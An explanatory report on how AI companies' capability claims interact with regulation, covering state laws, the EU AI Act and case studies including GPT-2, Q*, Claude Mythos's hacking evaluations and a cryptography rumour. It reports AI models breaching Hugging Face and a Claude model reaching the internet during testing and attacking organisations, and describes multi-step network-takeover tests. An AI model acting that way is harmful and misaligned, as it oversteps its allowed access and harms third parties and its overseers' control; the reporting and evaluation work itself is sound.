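# How AI companies' claims about their models affect regulation and self-regulation

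## Company claims, binding rules and voluntary commitments

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies regularly make public claims about what their models can do. Some are ordinary advertising, such as claims that a new model writes better software or scores higher on a test. In others, they warn that a model could help someone build a weapon, break into computer networks or escape its developer's control. Voters and lawmakers hear both while governments decide how strictly to regulate the industry. The companies also publish promises about how they will manage the dangers, and in the United States those promises were for several years the main rules for the most advanced models.

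A capability claim is a statement by an AI company, or by someone inside it, about what a model can do. A danger claim is a capability claim that a model could cause serious harm. A company exaggerates when it claims more than its own evidence supported at the time, even if the claim later proves true. A leaked claim is one about an unreleased model or result that becomes public before the company chooses to publish it.

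### Where the claims appear

The most familiar channel for company claims is the launch post, a website announcement of a new model that usually includes test scores. In February 2026, for example, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The article draws on monitoring by the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

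Companies often publish a system card alongside the launch post, a longer technical document that describes their safety tests. Claims about a model's dangers often appear there in dry language. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, rated its cybersecurity capability as "High", a label no earlier OpenAI model had received.

Executives' essays range more widely, tend to focus on where the technology is heading, and include few test results. Securities filings, the documents a company must give investors when it sells shares to the public, carry more legal risk because investors can sue over misleading statements. They also list things that might go wrong, and lawyers have their own reasons to make those lists long. Staff speak in interviews, on social media and sometimes in resignation letters. Leaks come from draft web pages, internal memos and anonymous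 sources, usually without the technical document that would accompany a launch.

Companies also disclose accidents. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). These are also danger claims, but they are unusually easy to check because the affected organisations can compare the company's account with their own records.

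### Why outsiders struggle to check them

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of advanced AI as highly opaque. For the most part, companies check safety themselves or hire outside evaluators to test the finished product. Outsiders who doubt a score published at launch can rerun the test, but they can't do this for claims about an unreleased model. Companies may use their strongest systems internally for long periods before selling them.

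When the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for the updated Deep Think, a spokesperson said that the mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the public had probably been using a new, unannounced model during that week.

A company can have reason to overstate a model's capabilities in a launch post and understate them in a risk assessment, so outsiders can't simply assume that companies overstate. Making a model sound powerful helps to market it, but a finding of dangerous capability can bring burdensome obligations under the company's safety policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, said that its earlier version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities",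 though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result.

### From company policy to market recall

Rules for AI companies differ in who writes them, who checks compliance and what happens to a company that breaks them. Under self-regulation, the weakest form, companies set their own rules and face no legal penalty for breaking them. Governments can enforce binding regulation, the strongest form, with fines or by keeping a model off the market.

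The basic instrument of self-regulation is the safety framework, a published policy in which a company names the harms it worries about and sets a threshold of dangerous capability for each. The company promises to test its models against these thresholds and add safeguards when a model crosses one. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google has a Frontier Safety Framework, and xAI has a Risk Management Framework. Google commits to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In the version of its framework published in August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. In each case the company sets the thresholds, runs and interprets the tests, and can rewrite the policy.

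When companies make a voluntary commitment jointly, governments and rivals witness it. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the major US developers promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks. A year earlier, several companies had made a broader set of promises to the White House. Breaking such a promise may be embarrassing, but no law penalizes it. The federal government has kept to a voluntary approach. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new models.

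Transparency laws go further by making companies publish what they do. The first in the United States was California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025. The law, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier" models, which are trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and puts the heaviest duties on "large" developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law also bars retaliation against staff who report dangers.

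The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does over $1 billion of damage to property. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow and would probably exclude a case where an AI agent hacked another company but injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

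California's SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models. As worded, the ban covers companies that exaggerate such a risk as well as those that hide it. It does not cover exaggerated claims about coding or mathematics, and it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption was added by amendment, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement that companies publish risk assessments of their internal models. Companies now send summaries of those assessments to the state in confidence, which gives officials some information about unreleased models, while the public must wait until launch.

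New York's RAISE Act borrows most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and its final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter, at 72 hours, and a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules. Large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. On November 17, 2026, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

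Publishing a company's account of itself does not show that the account is accurate. Illinois tried to address this with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it was the third state law of this type and the first to require outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits fees that depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers the whole section of the act that contains the state's own ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so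 an auditor will in principle have to consider whether a company's claims about danger were honest. It is uncertain whether there will be enough qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins expect a small pool at first, because accountants may lack knowledge of AI safety and safety researchers may never have performed a formal audit.

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Its AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, which users can adapt to many tasks, and adds duties for providers of models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one of these models, and must assess and reduce its risks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model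 for testing and require safeguards. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies do not need the Commission's approval before launching a model.

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It is also short of staff. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites an estimate that its supervision of general-purpose models will need at least 160 staff by 2030. By December 6, 2026 the Commission had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches and was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that formal investigations could open that month or in January. It is unclear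 how far they could go, because the Act exempts research and the breaches happened during testing.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
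| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum penalty is much higher in Europe than in California. California's maximum equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for counting as large. Christoph calculates that the European maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

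The American laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. Congress could still override them, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that it do so.

### How promises become law

Voluntary commitments and binding rules overlap considerably. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. They required large developers to have a framework and made it illegal to violate that framework. New York and Illinois did the same. These laws turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty, although each company still decides most of what its framework contains.

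That leaves a company free to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher considers the legal version much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If Gallagher is right, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance while telling the public very little about safety. One argument for the looser approach, from the policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, is that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write the best standards into a statute.

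In the EU, a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's binding duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has declined. The duties apply whether or not a company signs, but companies that don't sign can expect more questions from the European Commission. If a provider under scrutiny offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding.

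Even a voluntary standard may count in court. American judges deciding negligence cases look at what was reasonable, which can be stricter than what was customary. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 ruling against a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court weighed the price of a radio against the value of the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that ignored a recognised safety standard might be liable for the resulting damage. However, this applies only after someone has suffered damage, and that person must prove what caused it.

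### Two questions about claims and motives

People often confuse whether capability claims, especially exaggerated or leaked ones, justify binding laws with whether they produce them. A claim justifies a law if it gives lawmakers a good reason to pass it, which depends on the evidence behind the claim, the size of the harm and whether the law would reduce that harm. A claim produces a law if lawmakers would have acted later, differently or not at all without the claim. Lawmakers may pass an unnecessary law because a false alarm frightened them, or may act no differently after an accurate warning.

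Laws result from regulatory pressure, which is the demand for binding rules from voters, legislators, officials and the press, whatever the merits of those rules. Tracing that pressure requires dates, hearings, successive drafts and officials' accounts of what moved them, because the text of a law is only a partial guide. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature refers to advances in AI capabilities that could pose catastrophic risks, and credits an expert report and testimony at hearings. These stated reasons do not show that any particular company's warning won a vote, and the cut in the maximum penalty suggests that other pressures also influenced the bill.

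The public's beliefs about companies' motives can also affect self-regulation. A company that warns about its own product may want to inform people, impress investors or bring about rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Outsiders have to guess at the motive, and even a wrong guess can influence whether they trust the company's safety promises and whether anyone objects when it drops them. A trusted company may still drop a promise. In February 2026 Anthropic, which in Gallagher's judgement had the strongest safety reputation in the industry, gave up its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

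## Exaggerated and leaked claims, tested on four cases

It is fairer to judge an AI company's claim by the evidence the company had when it spoke than by what happened later. Commentators often call a warning exaggerated because no disaster followed, or vindicated because a later model turned out to be dangerous, but the company could not have known about those events. Asking whether the claim went beyond the evidence is also more useful to a lawmaker who has to decide before the outcome is known.

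### What counts as exaggeration

Suppose a company tests its model on ten simulated office networks and the model takes over three of them. The company can fairly say that its model sometimes takes over simulated networks. If it announces that the model can break into any bank, it has exaggerated. This is true even if someone shows a year later that the model could have broken into most banks, because the company was guessing when it made the claim.

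A careful company can make a false claim without exaggerating if it relies on a test with a flaw that nobody has spotted.

Forecasts are harder to judge because nobody has decisive evidence about the future. If a company says its model may help criminals within a year and gives its reasons, but this doesn't happen, the company has made an honest mistake. It exaggerates if it sounds more certain than its reasons justify, for instance by writing "will" when they support only "might".

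Dramatic wording is also easy to confuse with exaggeration. A rough way to tell them apart is to take out the adjectives and ask what would have to be true for the claim to be right. A company that calls its model "a step change" has claimed almost nothing measurable, but one that calls it "far ahead of every other model" has claimed a gap in test scores, which outsiders can check once they have access to the model.

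A speaker can be sincere and still exaggerate. Researchers who have just watched a model do something startling may believe far more than they have shown, and they exaggerate if they say so in public. The main difficulty in judging such claims is that outsiders rarely see everything a company knew, so most verdicts have to stay provisional. Judging each speaker separately also helps, because a newspaper can turn a careful statement into a reckless one.

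### What counts as a leak

A leak can be accidental, such as a file left on an open server, or deliberate, such as an insider talking to a journalist without permission. If executives arrange for a journalist to hear the story, the company has published it through an unusual channel. Outsiders often can't tell an unauthorised disclosure from an arranged one, because the journalist protects the source in both cases.

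With a rumour, unlike a leak, nobody can point to a document or a first-hand witness. Rumours often grow around a real leak, though, and then the task is to separate what came from inside the company from what people added as they passed it on.

A leaked internal memo may be more candid than an official announcement. Many readers assume the same of leaked material in general, but this is a poor assumption for a draft press release, which the company wrote to impress the public.

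### GPT-2 and the model "too dangerous to release"

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue any passage a user gave it. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and produce spam in bulk.

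OpenAI had good evidence about what GPT-2 could do. The model beat earlier systems on seven of eight standard tests of predicting text, and OpenAI published samples of its writing. The company also acknowledged limits, estimating that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data. OpenAI had much less evidence about harm. Nobody had measured whether readers would believe the text, or whether propagandists and fraudsters wanted such a tool when they could already hire cheap writers.

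OpenAI was fairly open about this gap. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The press was less careful, and the model soon became known as "too dangerous to release". Some researchers objected to the decision. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher then at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while preventing others from reproducing its work.

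Better evidence emerged over the next nine months as OpenAI released larger versions in stages. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles, and in one group 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. When the researchers later compared model sizes, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next largest scored 6.72, so withholding the full model had given very little protection. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of the full model that they had trained themselves with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

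OpenAI described GPT-2's abilities accurately, and its warning was a properly hedged forecast. The headlines were exaggerated, and OpenAI deserves some of the blame because refusing to release a model conveys more alarm than a paragraph of caveats can offset. The Cornell results can't justify the February warning, since OpenAI didn't have them then. The large amount of text later generated by much stronger models doesn't show that OpenAI was right about GPT-2 either.

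### Q* and the letter to the board

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, and he returned within days. On November 22, Reuters reported that before the dismissal, several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters relied on two anonymous sources and had not seen the letter. It also reported that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") could be a breakthrough towards AI that outperforms people at most valuable work.

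The report's evidence was modest. Q* could reportedly solve certain mathematical problems at about the level of a schoolchild. This excited the researchers because language models of the time were unreliable at arithmetic and logic, where only one answer is correct, and progress there suggested that the method would keep improving with more computing power. Reuters could not verify any of this, and a source told The Verge, a technology news site, that the board had never received such a letter. Altman later declined to explain what Q* was but called the episode an "unfortunate leak", which suggested that the project existed.

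In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released the resulting model, o1, which it had trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. The other leading developers soon adopted the same approach, and within a year reasoning models from OpenAI and Google had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

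If the Reuters account is right, insiders deliberately leaked two claims of very different quality. The claim that OpenAI had found a promising way to improve mathematical reasoning was well founded, and anyone who dismissed Q* as gossip missed one of the more important developments of the decade. The claim that it could threaten humanity went well beyond what success at school mathematics could support. OpenAI rated even o1 a "medium" risk under its safety framework, low enough for release. Unless the researchers had evidence that has never become public, the second claim was exaggerated, despite the later success of reasoning models.

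For almost ten months, however, nobody outside OpenAI could tell the two apart, because the Q* story came without test scores or a technical document and the company would not discuss it. The dramatic claim got most of the attention.

### Claude Mythos

The Mythos leak is much better documented. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed on March 26, 2026 that Anthropic had left a draft launch post in a data store that anyone could search. Two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, had each found the material. Anthropic's blogging software made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting, and close to 3,000 unpublished files had built up in the data store, including a document about an employee's parental leave and plans for a private retreat for European chief executives.

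Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed the file store to the public after Fortune, the magazine that broke the story, contacted the company. The other files make this explanation easy to believe, since they mentioned someone's parental leave, which a company staging a leak for publicity would have little reason to include.

The draft was marketing copy that already had headings and a publication date. In it, Anthropic said the new model, Claude Mythos, was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6, then its best public model, on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It also predicted a wave of models that would exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could fix them. A spokesperson then confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change".

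Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not put it on general sale. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the members and puts Anthropic's contribution at up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and reported several serious vulnerabilities that Mozilla then fixed.

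The best independent check came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of exercise. In the simpler kind, known as capture-the-flag, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

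Real attacks involve many such steps in sequence, so AISI had also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's performance was still rising when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process, so a better-funded attacker might have got further.

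Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a second simulation built around industrial control systems. That failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office part of the network.

These results support the claim that Mythos was ahead of other models, at least those AISI compared it with. Whether it was "far ahead" depends on the test. AISI found a significant improvement on the multi-step simulations but described the capture-the-flag scores as continued improvement in a field already moving quickly.

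The results give less support to the prediction about defenders. AISI's simulated networks had no security staff monitoring them and few of the defensive tools that a large company would use, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, took this to mean that it was still unclear whether Mythos posed the fundamental threat that Anthropic described.

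Critics also noticed that Anthropic had not published a false-positive rate for Mythos, meaning the share of its reported vulnerabilities that turn out not to be real. A model that flags a thousand flaws, 950 of them real, is a powerful tool for both attackers and defenders. If only 50 are real, skilled people must spend weeks sorting through the rest, and older scanning software might do as well. Mozilla's repairs show that some of the findings were real, but not how many reports people had to read to find them.

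AISI tested a newer version in May. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it took over "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. It also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Ten attempts is a small sample, and a model that succeeds in three of them could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be partly luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before.

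The main claim about Mythos, that it was unusually good at hacking, was not an exaggeration. Anthropic had its own scores when it wrote the draft, and an outside tester found much the same thing within weeks. The forecast that such models would "far outpace the efforts of defenders" went beyond anything Anthropic or AISI had shown by April, because nobody had published a test against a properly defended network. Governments that later responded to Mythos therefore had good reason to worry about neglected systems, but less reason to expect good defences to collapse.

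### The rumour that AI had broken RSA

RSA is an encryption method that protects much of the internet. It is secure because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but working out the primes from the result is extremely hard. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do it using a method known since the 1990s, but no one has built such a machine. A shortcut that worked on ordinary computers would be an emergency because people could use it to break RSA with machines that already exist.

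In the last full week of November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a way to factor large numbers. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) traces the story to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist with a widely read blog. Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain", on the word of several reliable sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to code-breaking. As other people repeated the story, they narrowed his broad claim about code-breaking to a claim that AI had learned to factor large numbers.

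The rumour seemed plausible because AI had just solved several problems that experts had thought out of reach. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. Anthropic had also published an attack, developed by one of its researchers with Mythos Preview, that halved the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Two other results concerned RSA. Google DeepMind researchers had reported that AI agents found two weaknesses in systems using 1,024-bit RSA keys, and an Anthropic engineer had used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number. The engineer coordinated a great deal of computing power but used no new method. RSA-2048, the version now in common use, relies on 617-digit numbers.

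Two more events drew attention to the story over the weekend of November 28. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reports that Anthropic engineer Steve Weis shared a link to a statement that did not yet exist. The link was to a page belonging to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. Elon Musk then said he too had heard "from a few people" that an AI company might have cracked RSA-2048. On Monday morning, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency announced its experts were reviewing the claim.

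Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had commented by Monday afternoon. The first informed correction came from someone outside the companies, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had obtained a copy of Anthropic's unpublished result. He called it "very significant" but said it had nothing to do with RSA (EconoTimes, *Kobeissi Says Anthropic Cryptography Result Does Not Concern RSA*, 2026). A US government source described the work as theoretical, and Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer at MIT, said it would not threaten today's encryption (Constantin, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, 2026).

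Anthropic published four papers that evening about the systems cryptographers have designed to replace RSA and withstand quantum computers. Several of these systems rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, in which certain points are very hard to find. Two standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra repeating structure to keep the keys short. One paper described a way for a quantum computer to exploit that structure, which an unreleased Claude model had found. The other three gave reasons to trust some kinds of lattice system more.

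CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack is important to theorists and harmless at present. Cryptographers describe an attack by how fast the computation it requires grows as the lattice gets larger. In the panel's notation, *n* is the size of each structured block and *k* is the number of blocks. With *k* fixed, the computation required by the new attack is *n* raised to the power *c* × log *n*, where *c* is a constant. That grows far more slowly than the exponential rate cryptographers had hoped for.

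The constant *c* makes an enormous difference at the sizes used in practice. NIST's standards set *n* at 256, whose base-2 logarithm is 8, so the formula gives 2 raised to the power 64*c*. If *c* were 1, the attack would take about 2⁶⁴ steps and seriously threaten the standards, but if *c* were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the standards. The panel calls the amount of computation "galactic" and notes that older attacks would need much less, though they are also hopelessly impractical.

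The result also matters less than it first appears because the attack gains its advantage as *n* grows, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA become stronger by increasing *k* and keeping *n* fixed. CIRG still expects the attack to improve soon, but is unsure whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new systems, preferably at the highest security level they can manage, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far less effort. On December 3 NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

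Anthropic did not exaggerate these results when it published them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that they had no "practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems" but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, and *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reach similar conclusions. Anyone can read the proofs, and a computer has checked them.

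Nobody has published evidence for the rumour that AI has broken RSA-2048. Aaronson's original statement holds up well, since Anthropic did have an important code-breaking result, but people appear to have added the claim about RSA as the story spread. The rumour was built around a partial leak, and no AI company ever made the RSA claim.

Anthropic could have stopped the speculation about RSA sooner. It had shared its results with members of CIRG on November 16, so it knew for two weeks that the forthcoming papers were not about RSA. *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by more than 15% on the Monday and held most of their gains the next morning, after the papers had come out. *Anthropic's AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn't break anything* (Walsh, 2026) accuses AI company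 staff of deliberately posting ominous hints, and complains that security teams wasted a week answering worried customers' questions.

Weis's link gives that complaint some basis, but it doesn't prove a plan. We can see from the share price who benefited, but people can benefit from a rumour they did not start. Anthropic also had a respectable reason to wait, because researchers who find a weakness normally warn the affected parties and let experts check the work before discussing it. That would explain why it kept the papers private, but not why it could not say that they were not about RSA.

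### The discoveries that nobody has published

Walsh and Tangermann both wrote on December 1, and Tangermann called the affair a "nothing burger". That verdict looked premature the next day, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal cybersecurity offices issued a joint statement. They said that AI companies had privately told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately.

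The details suggest that the officials were not talking about Anthropic's papers, though Matishak and Martin found this unclear at the time. The papers concern a future threat to the new standards, while the officials spoke of systems already in use. The NSA also left the lattice-based standards unchanged and told people to adopt them, which would be odd advice if it had just learned that those standards were the problem. Britain's cybersecurity agency has since said that the unpublished discoveries are separate from Anthropic's papers.

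Very little else is public. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several methods the government has not approved, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but it doesn't say that anyone has broken them. It suggests longer versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. The agency would hardly recommend that if it thought someone had found a fast general way to factor large numbers.

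The people who dismissed the rumour were right about RSA-2048, as far as anyone can tell, and right that the papers put nobody's bank account at risk, but they were wrong to conclude that AI had found nothing of concern about current encryption. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the private disclosures were accurate or exaggerated, because they have no evidence to compare them with. Officials who saw at least some of that evidence thought it serious enough to press for expensive changes, though they had wanted those changes anyway.

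The disclosures may also help explain Anthropic's silence. If it was one of the companies that had warned the government, a broad assurance that current encryption was safe would have misled people. Anthropic might have been able to make a narrower statement about RSA, but even that would have let attackers rule it out as a target.

### A claim that was too weak

Companies can also claim less than their evidence supports. An understatement in a risk report rarely makes headlines, and outsiders usually can't detect it. In November 2026, METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found an example because Anthropic had let it read the private version of a public document.

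This case concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build better models, which then help even more, the technology could advance faster than companies or governments can respond. Anthropic's safety policy therefore contains a threshold for this acceleration. Cotra (2026) gives its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI must be a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

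In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the confidential version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

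The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it mattered here because the threshold was two. The public sentence placed Anthropic clearly on the safe side of a threshold it privately thought it might have crossed. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

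Anthropic can defend the public sentence as its best estimate, but it left out its doubt about that estimate, which a regulator would have wanted to know. The sentence was therefore a mild understatement. This fits Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure to play down capabilities under an earlier version of the policy.

METR's better-known finding is about a later date and should not be used to judge the August report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many test scores. It had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, but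 other reasonable assumptions about test difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80% of the October speed-up to AI and called that figure subjective.

Outsiders had mostly expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it put its own speed-up at 1.5 times or more. That minimum was consistent with METR's estimate, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for the company's best guess.

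Even now the public has to take much of this on trust. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff from August 12 to October 29, but it did not ask to use the unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

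Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold. Four days later, Anthropic amended the filing for its sale of shares to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current models.

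## Whether an exaggerated claim is a reason for binding regulation

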